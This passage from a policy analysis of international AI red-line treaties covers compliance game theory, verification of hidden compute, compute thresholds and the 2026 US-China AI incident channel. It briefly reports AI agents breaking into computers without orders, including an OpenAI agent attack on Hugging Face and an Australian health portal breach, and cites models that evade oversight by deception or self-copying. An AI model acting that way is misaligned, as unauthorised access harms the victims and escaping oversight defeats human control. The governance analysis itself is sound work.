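4. Anyone proposing a looser threshold must first submit evidence to the joint body, which publishes its opinion before the vote.

Under the second rule, a freeze would keep a safe system halted if the test is faulty. The rule therefore needs an exception for corrections, and Epoch AI's practice suggests how to limit it. When Epoch found a grading error in January 2026, it regraded the earlier answers to that problem. It also found a faulty problem statement, and reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10 percent. If a treaty required the same, a government could not obtain a correction that helped only its own system.

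None of these rules can stop the parties from loosening the trigger if they all want to, because the parties to a treaty can change or end it at any time by common consent. If the United States and China both had systems close to the threshold and wanted to continue developing them, the rules would delay them by a few months at most and require them to publish the evidence against the change before they voted.

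## Whether rival states would keep the commitment

A government that cannot persuade the others to loosen a trigger can still break its promise in secret. Its choice depends on what it would gain by carrying on, how likely its rival is to find out, and how much time the rival would then have to react.

### The two-state game

Suppose two states have agreed to hold back their most advanced AI work, and each can either comply or advance in secret. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assigns these payoffs to the four outcomes:

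| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| A advances | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

Each state values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if neither gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both hold back, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. Development lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each state's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both hold back and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race.

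Both states prefer mutual restraint to a race. But A does better by advancing whether or not B complies. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if B complies, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if B cheats. B is in the same position, so without monitoring they race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it depends more on the order of the payoffs than on their size. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. A government that put the risk of advancing alone above 34 percent would do worse by cheating than by complying if its rival complied.

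Monitoring lowers the expected value of cheating, because a rival that discovers it in time restarts its own program and both states end up in the race, which is worth 1.0. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. A rival can therefore deter a secret program without being nearly certain of catching it.

### What a trigger changes

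In this game, both states have already stopped. Under an if-then commitment, they keep working until a system crosses the trigger, so a government has other ways to avoid stopping.

A government can avoid finding out about break-ins by its own AI systems, and then it has none to report. Treating a missed test as crossing the red line, as proposed earlier, prevents this only for systems that the other parties know about.

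A state can also stop just short of the red line without breaking any rule. It can keep its best system below the threshold while it builds data centers and prepares the next training run. If it later decides to cross the line, it can cross it sooner, leaving its rival less time to notice.

Finally, a state can hide that it has crossed a red line. The temptation to do so depends on who must halt after an honest report. If both states stop, honesty is worth 2.5 in Gan's numbers, and a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to deter concealment. If only the reporting state stops and its rival advances for good, honesty is worth 0.6. Concealment is then better even if discovery is certain, because the race that follows is worth 1.0. A temporary one-party halt would fall in between. This is a strong argument for making the other parties give something up during a halt.

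A state's commitment can also weaken between signing and the time it must act. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use vastly superior AI to threaten their survival. They identify two problems that also apply to a promise to halt. First, when a state is on the verge of overwhelming power, a penalty that looks heavy today may seem trivial, and the state's leaders or their intentions may have changed. Second, voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, so a rival cannot rely on public opinion to enforce it.

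Capability triggers are the hardest to honor, because the duty to stop begins when a state has just learned that it has an unusually powerful system. A behavior trigger should be somewhat easier to honor, because a system that breaks into computers without orders also endangers its owner.

### How long a halt can hold

Gan adds time to the game to test whether a long pause by both a leader and a follower, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would give each side enough time to respond to a secret advance by the other. In the model, the follower starts six months behind.

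1. **Catch-up time.** The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up the leader's methods. If the leader stops, diffusion fades as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. With a gap *G*, own research at a constant speed *a*, and diffusion closing a share *δ* of the gap each month, catch-up time is (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*). The full model also lets research speed up. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up.
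2. **Reaction window.** If the follower advances secretly, the leader has the catch-up time, minus the time it needs to restart, in which to discover this and respond. Gan's main example assumes an instant restart, so the window begins at 12 months.
3. **Monitoring needed.** If monitoring would uncover a secret program at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance of a finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. A 32 percent chance requires *m* × *w* to be at least 0.383. A 12-month window needs 0.032 findings a month, which is an average wait of 31 months. Halving the window doubles the monitoring required.
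4. **What the states will pay.** Each gains 1.5 from restraint compared with a race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. Gan assumes a cost of 27 × *m*, which limits monitoring to 0.056 findings a month. That is enough to deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months.
5. **Growing compute.** Both states keep adding computing power during the pause, and Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. The visible gap between them stays the same, but a secret program that starts later has more chips and closes it faster.

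| Month of the pause | Reaction window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost of that monitoring to each state | Restraint minus that cost (a race is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost the states paying for it more than the agreement is worth to them. Changing one assumption at a time shifts the date substantially.

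| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

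Gan's model stops applying at 31.8 months, because the 36-month pause would then end before a cheating state could catch up. In it, matched safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 percent, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less attractive.

The last row is worrying for closely matched rivals. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, such states could at least begin an agreement.

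The calibration is illustrative. Gan takes several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumes others, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Four assumptions carry much of the result:

- **A temporary lead is decisive.** The model treats falling behind during the pause as a strategic loss. In the same scenario, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits all 36 months, the follower gets ahead, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first. If only that finish mattered, the follower's cheating would not be decisive.
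- **The leader's own cheating stays equally slow.** Gan fixes the follower's time to react to a secret advance by the leader at 12 months. If growing compute shortens that window too, the date can fall to month 12.4.
- **The threat to restart is believable.** The game's catastrophe risks are much lower than those in the scenario behind it, where a race carries an 80 percent risk. At that level, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat would deter nobody. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. On those figures, the agreement is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.
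- **Findings are always true.** The model has no false alarms, and both sides accept what monitoring finds.

Even when all of this holds, monitoring at the minimum level only ensures that a state would not gain from cheating on average. An attempt to cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome, because a state that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

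A six-month halt under the clause drafted earlier looks manageable, because the monitoring needed rises by only about 17 percent in that time. The window shrinks only while compute grows, so an open-ended halt would need either steadily tighter monitoring or a limit on new chips.

More seriously, the draft lets the other parties keep developing until they match the halted model, so a follower could legally close the leader's whole lead and then start cheating from an equal position. In Gan's model, if passing a rival is enough to be decisive, no amount of monitoring deters a state that starts level with its rival from cheating. If a 12-month lead is needed to be decisive, cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4. Parties to a long halt should therefore also cap research at some point before the follower catches up, although that would make the clause harder for the follower to accept.

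### Thresholds that nobody can locate

The states in Gan's model know exactly what they have promised not to do. A vaguely worded trigger would leave governments unsure, and experiments suggest that this could matter a great deal. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played for real money in 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member suffered a large loss.

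When the players knew all the figures, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In other versions, they knew only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or both. Players proposed a group target and made personal pledges before deciding what to buy, but neither was binding.

| What the players knew exactly | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
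|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Loss only | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold destroyed it, because buying another €1 chip was no longer worth the price. If the threshold is 150 and the others have bought 135, a player can spend €6 on the last 15 chips and save €15 for certain. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more €1 chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15, and the chip pays back €0.05, for a total of €0.20. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others, then mostly bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

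In a second study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. The 500 students again played in groups of ten, with the loss fixed at €15. Their theory predicted that cooperation would fail once the range of possible thresholds was wider than 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of an expensive chip.

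| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss, while no group in the third row avoided it. The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so the two studies may share those groups. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which even a very uncertain threshold was better than none.

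An AI treaty involves two thresholds: the point at which AI becomes catastrophically dangerous and the trigger written into the treaty. Nobody knows where the first lies, and better drafting cannot change that, but negotiators can make the trigger as exact as they like. In the experiments, however, crossing the threshold automatically caused a loss, whereas a state that crosses a treaty line may suffer nothing unless the other parties penalize it. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about climate change and recommend enforcement like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which made it costly to stay outside the treaty. An exact AI trigger would need a comparably predictable penalty. One encouraging result is that governments may not have to agree on how bad an AI catastrophe would be.

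Experiments in which students play for a few euros cannot show how governments would behave. The players were equals who faced the same loss, and nobody could gain power over the others by refusing to contribute. They saw everyone's contributions afterward, so nobody could cheat in secret, and they had no generals, companies or voters to satisfy. The groups also had ten members, whereas two leading AI states would deal with each other repeatedly and could threaten each other directly. The experiments are good evidence that an uncertain threshold can undermine a promise even when everyone wants to avoid the disaster, but they provide little evidence about whether an exact threshold would restrain a state that saw a chance to get ahead.

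### When inspection is itself a threat

The only drawback of monitoring that Gan considers is the resources it uses. Inspections can also expose military secrets, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. They say fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain the lack of agreements, because a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspection. In their model, if openness had no military downside, the two sides would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

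Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible. Meeting both requirements is harder when the activity being limited is small, quick or easily mistaken for civilian work, and when it takes place near other secrets.

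The historical cases fit this conflict between verification and secrecy fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed its military weakness, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard." In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors at presidential palaces and security offices. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but those sites also held information about Saddam Hussein's personal protection, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Officials who dislike an agreement can also use secrecy as an excuse, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how severe the conflict is.

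The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that inspections can be designed to expose fewer secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them itself. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

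For AI, verification conflicts mildly with military secrecy when inspectors count chips and severely when they test models. Testers with enough access to find out whether a system breaks into computers would also learn how well it attacks networks, which is valuable information for a rival's military. Most of these systems also have valuable civilian uses, which governments do not want to restrict. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this dilemma for military technology in general.

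An equivalent of the missile sensor would be a test run on sealed machines inside the developing state, with only the agreed result leaving the building. Both sides would have to trust the machines. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. The joint body of safety institutes could do this. But each state would have to believe that its rival had no influence over the inspectors.

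In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after social unrest or a change of leadership can lead rivals that expected deception to accept intensive verification as a calculated risk.

Without an agreed inspection system, states might rely on spying and the threat of sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that this would require AI projects secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt. They doubt this balance would be stable. They also argue that governments should build the legal and technical means to stop AI development before they need them. A state that discovers cheating and then takes months to create a response loses some of the time it had to react.

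### Which hidden crossings rivals could detect

Most recent proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on hardware. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight of these proposals and divide verification into three parts: controlling chips in known data centers, tracking new chips, and finding chips that a state has hidden. They consider the first two feasible for now. Only a few firms make the most advanced chips and their essential components, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. At known sites, inspectors could monitor the chips and cut the power if necessary.

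Finding hidden chips is the weak point in verification. Researchers usually measure a data center's capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One computer program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container.

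These limits assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Of the 20.2 million AI chips they count worldwide, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner, and they think about a million may remain unaccounted for. The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

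A state has several ways to conceal a large site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, which a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers could supply without using the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that an underwater data center is possible but probably a much harder way to cheat than the alternatives, because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance.

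*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining satellite images with suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites. It also proposes adapting nuclear inspectors' practice of checking a building's design to make sure that a declared data center has no hidden rooms.

A secret program might not need to be very large. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research is equivalent to what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support, and the rest of its progress comes from diffusion. If the leader had a million H100-equivalents, that would be 17,000, which a determined state might be able to hide. Some treaty proposals would cover much smaller clusters. The draft by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of 16 H100s or more, and no satellite could pick out a cluster that small.

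Hardware checks also can't show whether an AI system has ignored its limits, which is what a behavior trigger depends on. At most, they can reveal the undeclared data center where the system runs. Even that may be impossible, because running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a dangerous system could operate at a site too small to find.

| Crossing in a secret state program | How rivals might learn of it | Likely result |
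|---|---|---|
| A large training run at an undeclared site | Satellites, power use, missing chips, informants | Good chance above 100,000 H100-equivalents; uncertain between 10,000 and 100,000 if hidden |
| A training run below 10,000 H100-equivalents | Mainly informants and chip records | Probably missed |
| A model that reaches a capability threshold in a secret test | Informants or intercepted messages | Probably missed |
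| A break-in at a simulated hospital, or an escape within the state's own network | Informants or intercepted messages | Probably missed |
| A break-in at a foreign company or government | The victim's records | The victim may notice, but may be unable to prove which state's system did it |

The last row offers the best chance of detecting a behavior, but only after the harm is done. OpenAI itself connected the Hugging Face attack to its agents, and a secret military program would be unlikely to disclose such a link. Its government could also deny everything or describe the break-in as ordinary espionage.

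Rivals would depend mainly on human sources to detect crossings that stay inside a secret laboratory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats covert projects as a separate target in its catalog of 28 ways to check limits on research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protection. That protection would help most in companies and in countries with independent courts. An employee of a secret military program could face prison or worse, and the state running the program would decide whether to honor its promise of protection.

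## What governments have accepted and what has been proposed to them

Governments have acknowledged in writing that some AI models could pose severe risks, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither step requires anyone to halt AI development. Researchers have drafted treaties that would, but such treaties are not necessarily if-then commitments.

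### The Seoul statement of 2024

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds, and ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement. The ministers wanted to identify thresholds at which the risk from an advanced model would be severe unless someone took steps to reduce it. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one with the capability or propensity to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The word "propensity" matters for a behavioral red line because it extends the example to what a system tends to do, as well as what it can do.

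The ministers wrote only the beginning of an if-then commitment, with no threshold values and no promise of particular measures if a model crossed a threshold. The United States signed the statement, but China did not. The signatories hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

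### What Washington and Beijing published in September

After talks between the US and China in New York on September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI."

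Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. On September 25, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call super intelligence. The next exchange would take place by November. They had also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents."

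CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the US and Chinese governments announced the channel and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. Beijing confirmed the main points in a one-page statement that gave few details.

A communication channel is weaker than the notification mechanism Bessent had proposed. It allows a government to send a warning, whereas a duty to notify would put a government that kept quiet in breach. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The September agreement contains almost none of the five parts of an if-then clause.

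| Part of the clause | What the two governments agreed |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI "incident," with no definition |
| Test | None |
| Decision | Unstated; in practice, each government would judge its own incidents |
| Required response | None, not even a stated duty to send an alert |
| Release condition | None, since nothing has to stop |

### What officials added in November

Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech on November 10. He said that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the channel was for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Xinhua's report of the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward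 steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentions neither the channel nor the testing, and describes the two countries as still establishing the dialogue.

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

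Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They may have discussed AI privately, but press accounts of the meeting mention no session of the AI dialogue. Beijing would probably have publicized one, as it evidently did with two military working meetings that month. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) gives dates and places for both, one on crisis communication and one on safety at sea. If an AI session did take place, neither side announced an alert threshold or follow-up duty from it.

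Officials did describe one new understanding. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the same interview, he said the agreement meant that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. This second version is much narrower, because an AI system that picks a target for one drone is making a military decision but not launching a major operation.

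Nobody can settle which version is right because, VOA reports, no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. Both governments' published accounts did include the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Even with clear limits, the agreement would be an unconditional ban on something militaries choose to do, not an if-then commitment.

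| Subject | In writing | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments, with a round due by November | |
| Incident channel | Both governments, without terms | Alerts should concern serious incidents |
| Exchange of testing practices | | Bessent expects it |
| Human control of AI | China's account of what Xi said in Shenzhen | |
| Humans in military decisions | | Bessent's two versions |
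| Joint safety rules | | Trump said both leaders want moderate ones |

### Where the two leaders stand

Trump's position on AI regulation sounds contradictory. In a speech to leaders in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful." CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety regulations and would work together on them.

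The two statements are compatible if Trump objects mainly to international bodies making the rules. Washington and Beijing could each adopt the same rule under their own law, and he might not call that globalist. A joint body that could declare that an American system had crossed a red line would be much harder to reconcile with his speech.

He also fears losing the American lead. In September, he put the lead at one to two years and said, "I'm not looking to open it up." This objection applies to shared testing as well as to a halt. Bessent, who negotiated the channel, takes a similar view of the race. He warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won it (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

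Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control." Unlike Bessent's account of the military agreement, this statement is in China's published record, and it is broad enough to cover civilian systems. But it includes no condition or measure. Most governments believe they control their own AI projects, so they could endorse the statement and continue those projects unchanged.

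Liu Chong, a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing, has proposed grading risks into levels and attaching a response to each, instead of setting an abstract red line. This is closer to an if-then commitment. Governments that cannot agree on where catastrophe begins may still agree that one incident is worse than another. Small incidents would bring small duties, so reporting them honestly would have lighter consequences.

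Liu's approach also creates more thresholds to argue about, one at each boundary between levels. A government that could not plausibly deny an incident could still insist that the incident belonged one level lower. The incident channel would still be a natural place to try the idea, because its lowest level could require only an alert. The proposal is Liu's own, not the Chinese government's.

### Compute as a substitute trigger

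Many treaty designs limit training compute instead of defining dangerous behavior. Governments can count chips and, as Scholefield and colleagues note, can also deny them to developers that break the rules. Laws and proposals attach very different consequences to similar amounts of compute.

| Training compute, in operations | Law or proposal | What happens above that level |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Training needs approval and monitoring |
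| 10<sup>23</sup> | Treaty proposed by the researcher Tolga Bilge | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | MIRI draft | Training is illegal |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act | The model counts as posing systemic risk |
| 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Bilge's treaty | Nobody may develop the model |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked | The developer must report to the government |

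The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use in the MIRI draft. That is less than half the EU's threshold but four times the level at which the draft would ban new training. European legislators used their threshold to decide which models need closer attention. The MIRI researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they consider it worse to set the limit too high than too low.

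Any fixed compute threshold also becomes more permissive over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to review the threshold at least once a year and another to revise it as often as every couple of months.

Unlike a behavior trigger, a compute threshold leaves no test result to dispute, because a developer knows before a training run starts whether it will cross the threshold. But for the same reason, crossing it reveals nothing new about the system. The threshold limits training but does not detect dangerous behavior, so it would not be triggered if an AI agent trained below it broke into a hospital's network.

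Compute also divides the two countries politically. A shared limit would constrain the United States more, because it has more chips. The US government already restricts compute, but only for its rivals. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China would probably want those controls eased before it accepted a common threshold, but the US lead over China depends partly on keeping them.

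### Three proposed treaties

Strictly defined, an if-then commitment has a main duty that is inactive when the parties sign. A finding about a particular AI system activates the duty, which lasts until a release condition is met. Three proposals show how much difference this makes.

| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Safety institutes find that a model poses unacceptable risk | None; the ban applies once the agreement is in force | AI reaches the level of top human experts, which the plan places in 2035 |
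| Response | The state pauses the model's development | No training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and limits on research | A pause in advanced development until 2040 |
| Who decides | A network of national AI safety institutes | A council led by the United States and China | The United States and China |
| If-then in the strict sense? | Yes, but incomplete | No | Only if the level of AI, not the year, starts the pause |

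The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by Scholefield and colleagues, comes closest to an if-then commitment between states. It uses a compute threshold only to select the models that need oversight. Safety institutes then test those models during development, with access to their internal workings, while accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes determine that a model's risk is unacceptable, the responsible government must ensure that development pauses. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian projects, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

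The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and a pause follows if they determine that it does. The wording gives no instruction for an institute that is neither convinced of safety nor sure of danger. OpenAI and Anthropic were in that position four times between May 2025 and August 2026. The listed provisions also contain no release condition, although the developer's safety case could serve as one.

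The treaty's decision-maker may also be less independent than it looks. Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so each would have to accept the others' results. An American institute would then judge American models, and a Chinese institute would judge Chinese ones. China has no official institute, but five organizations together do similar work, so Beijing would have to choose one of them or create a new one for the treaty.

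Under the MIRI draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs, restrict research leading toward superintelligence, and put nearly all large groups of AI chips under inspection. People could keep using existing AI systems. The coalition could sanction countries that refused to cooperate and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations could proceed if the authorities approved them, but the ban itself would not depend on any prior discovery about an AI system.

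Scher and colleagues make a serious argument against waiting for a trigger. AI progress is uneven, and if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, governments might have little time to react once a trigger fires. Some advances could also make an agreement impossible to verify, for example if dangerous training no longer needed many specialized chips. A conditional treaty therefore depends on the trigger firing while the parties can still enforce the response. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist and that the United States would give up its lead. They include a staged version that builds up to the full ban.

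A conditional treaty requires less of states at the start than an unconditional one, but the events of 2026 may have narrowed the difference. An institute that took the treaty seriously might find that a model already in use poses an unacceptable risk, which could lead to the first pause soon after ratification.

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, is harder to classify. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and both countries make their research transparent. The pause has a capability trigger if the two governments stop because AI has reached that level, but it follows a timetable if they stop because it is 2035. A pause set by timetable would come too late if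 AI reached that level in 2031.

The restart date is also a weakness, because reaching a date does not show that the technology is safe. The pause would have to hold for 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the main example of Gan's model. On those illustrative numbers, Plan A would need cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips to last until 2040.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

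The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are operational and robustly enforced. By late November 2026, the two leading AI powers had a communication channel with no agreed terms and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. The understanding is the closest thing they have to a red line, but nothing enforces it. The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

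It has had more success in showing, through its workshops and six domains, where experts agree on the dangers. Turning that agreement into law would be slow even in willing countries. The study of twenty middle-power jurisdictions found that national rules mostly govern how people use AI, not what a model can do. A regulator that checks how banks use AI to approve loans may have no staff who can test a model's hacking skills and no power to stop a training run. Most of these governments would therefore need new laws and institutions before they could join a treaty with a capability trigger.

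An incident clause would better suit countries without a leading AI developer. They would receive alerts more often than they sent them, and they could use the warnings without being able to test a model themselves. Australia has already had reason to want such warnings. According to VOA, its government said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the Associated Press that the US–China notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow."

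Middle powers could also use their markets to put pressure on the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for an international organization to certify that countries meet common AI standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would put significant pressure on the United States or China only if a large group of buyers, such as the EU, joined first.

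### Which step is within reach

Notification is the only one of the three possible steps (notifying each other, testing together and halting) that is achievable now. The two governments have already accepted the principle of notification, and it does not require either to slow down. They still lack a threshold, a named office on each side, a deadline and some duty to act after an alert.

Experts disagree about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expects unauthorized access to be a likely trigger and told VOA that such access in either country could count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face, an American company, would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. ABC News describes the September proposal as covering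 incidents that could affect national security, which would let each government decide for itself which incidents qualify.

A first version could cover only access that crosses the border, with deadlines that are again only examples:

> If a party has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system under its jurisdiction has gained serious unauthorized access to a computer in the other party's territory, it shall alert the other party's named office within 48 hours. It shall state whether the system is still running and, within seven days, how the access occurred. The other party shall confirm receipt within six hours. An alert is not an admission that the sender has broken this or any other agreement.

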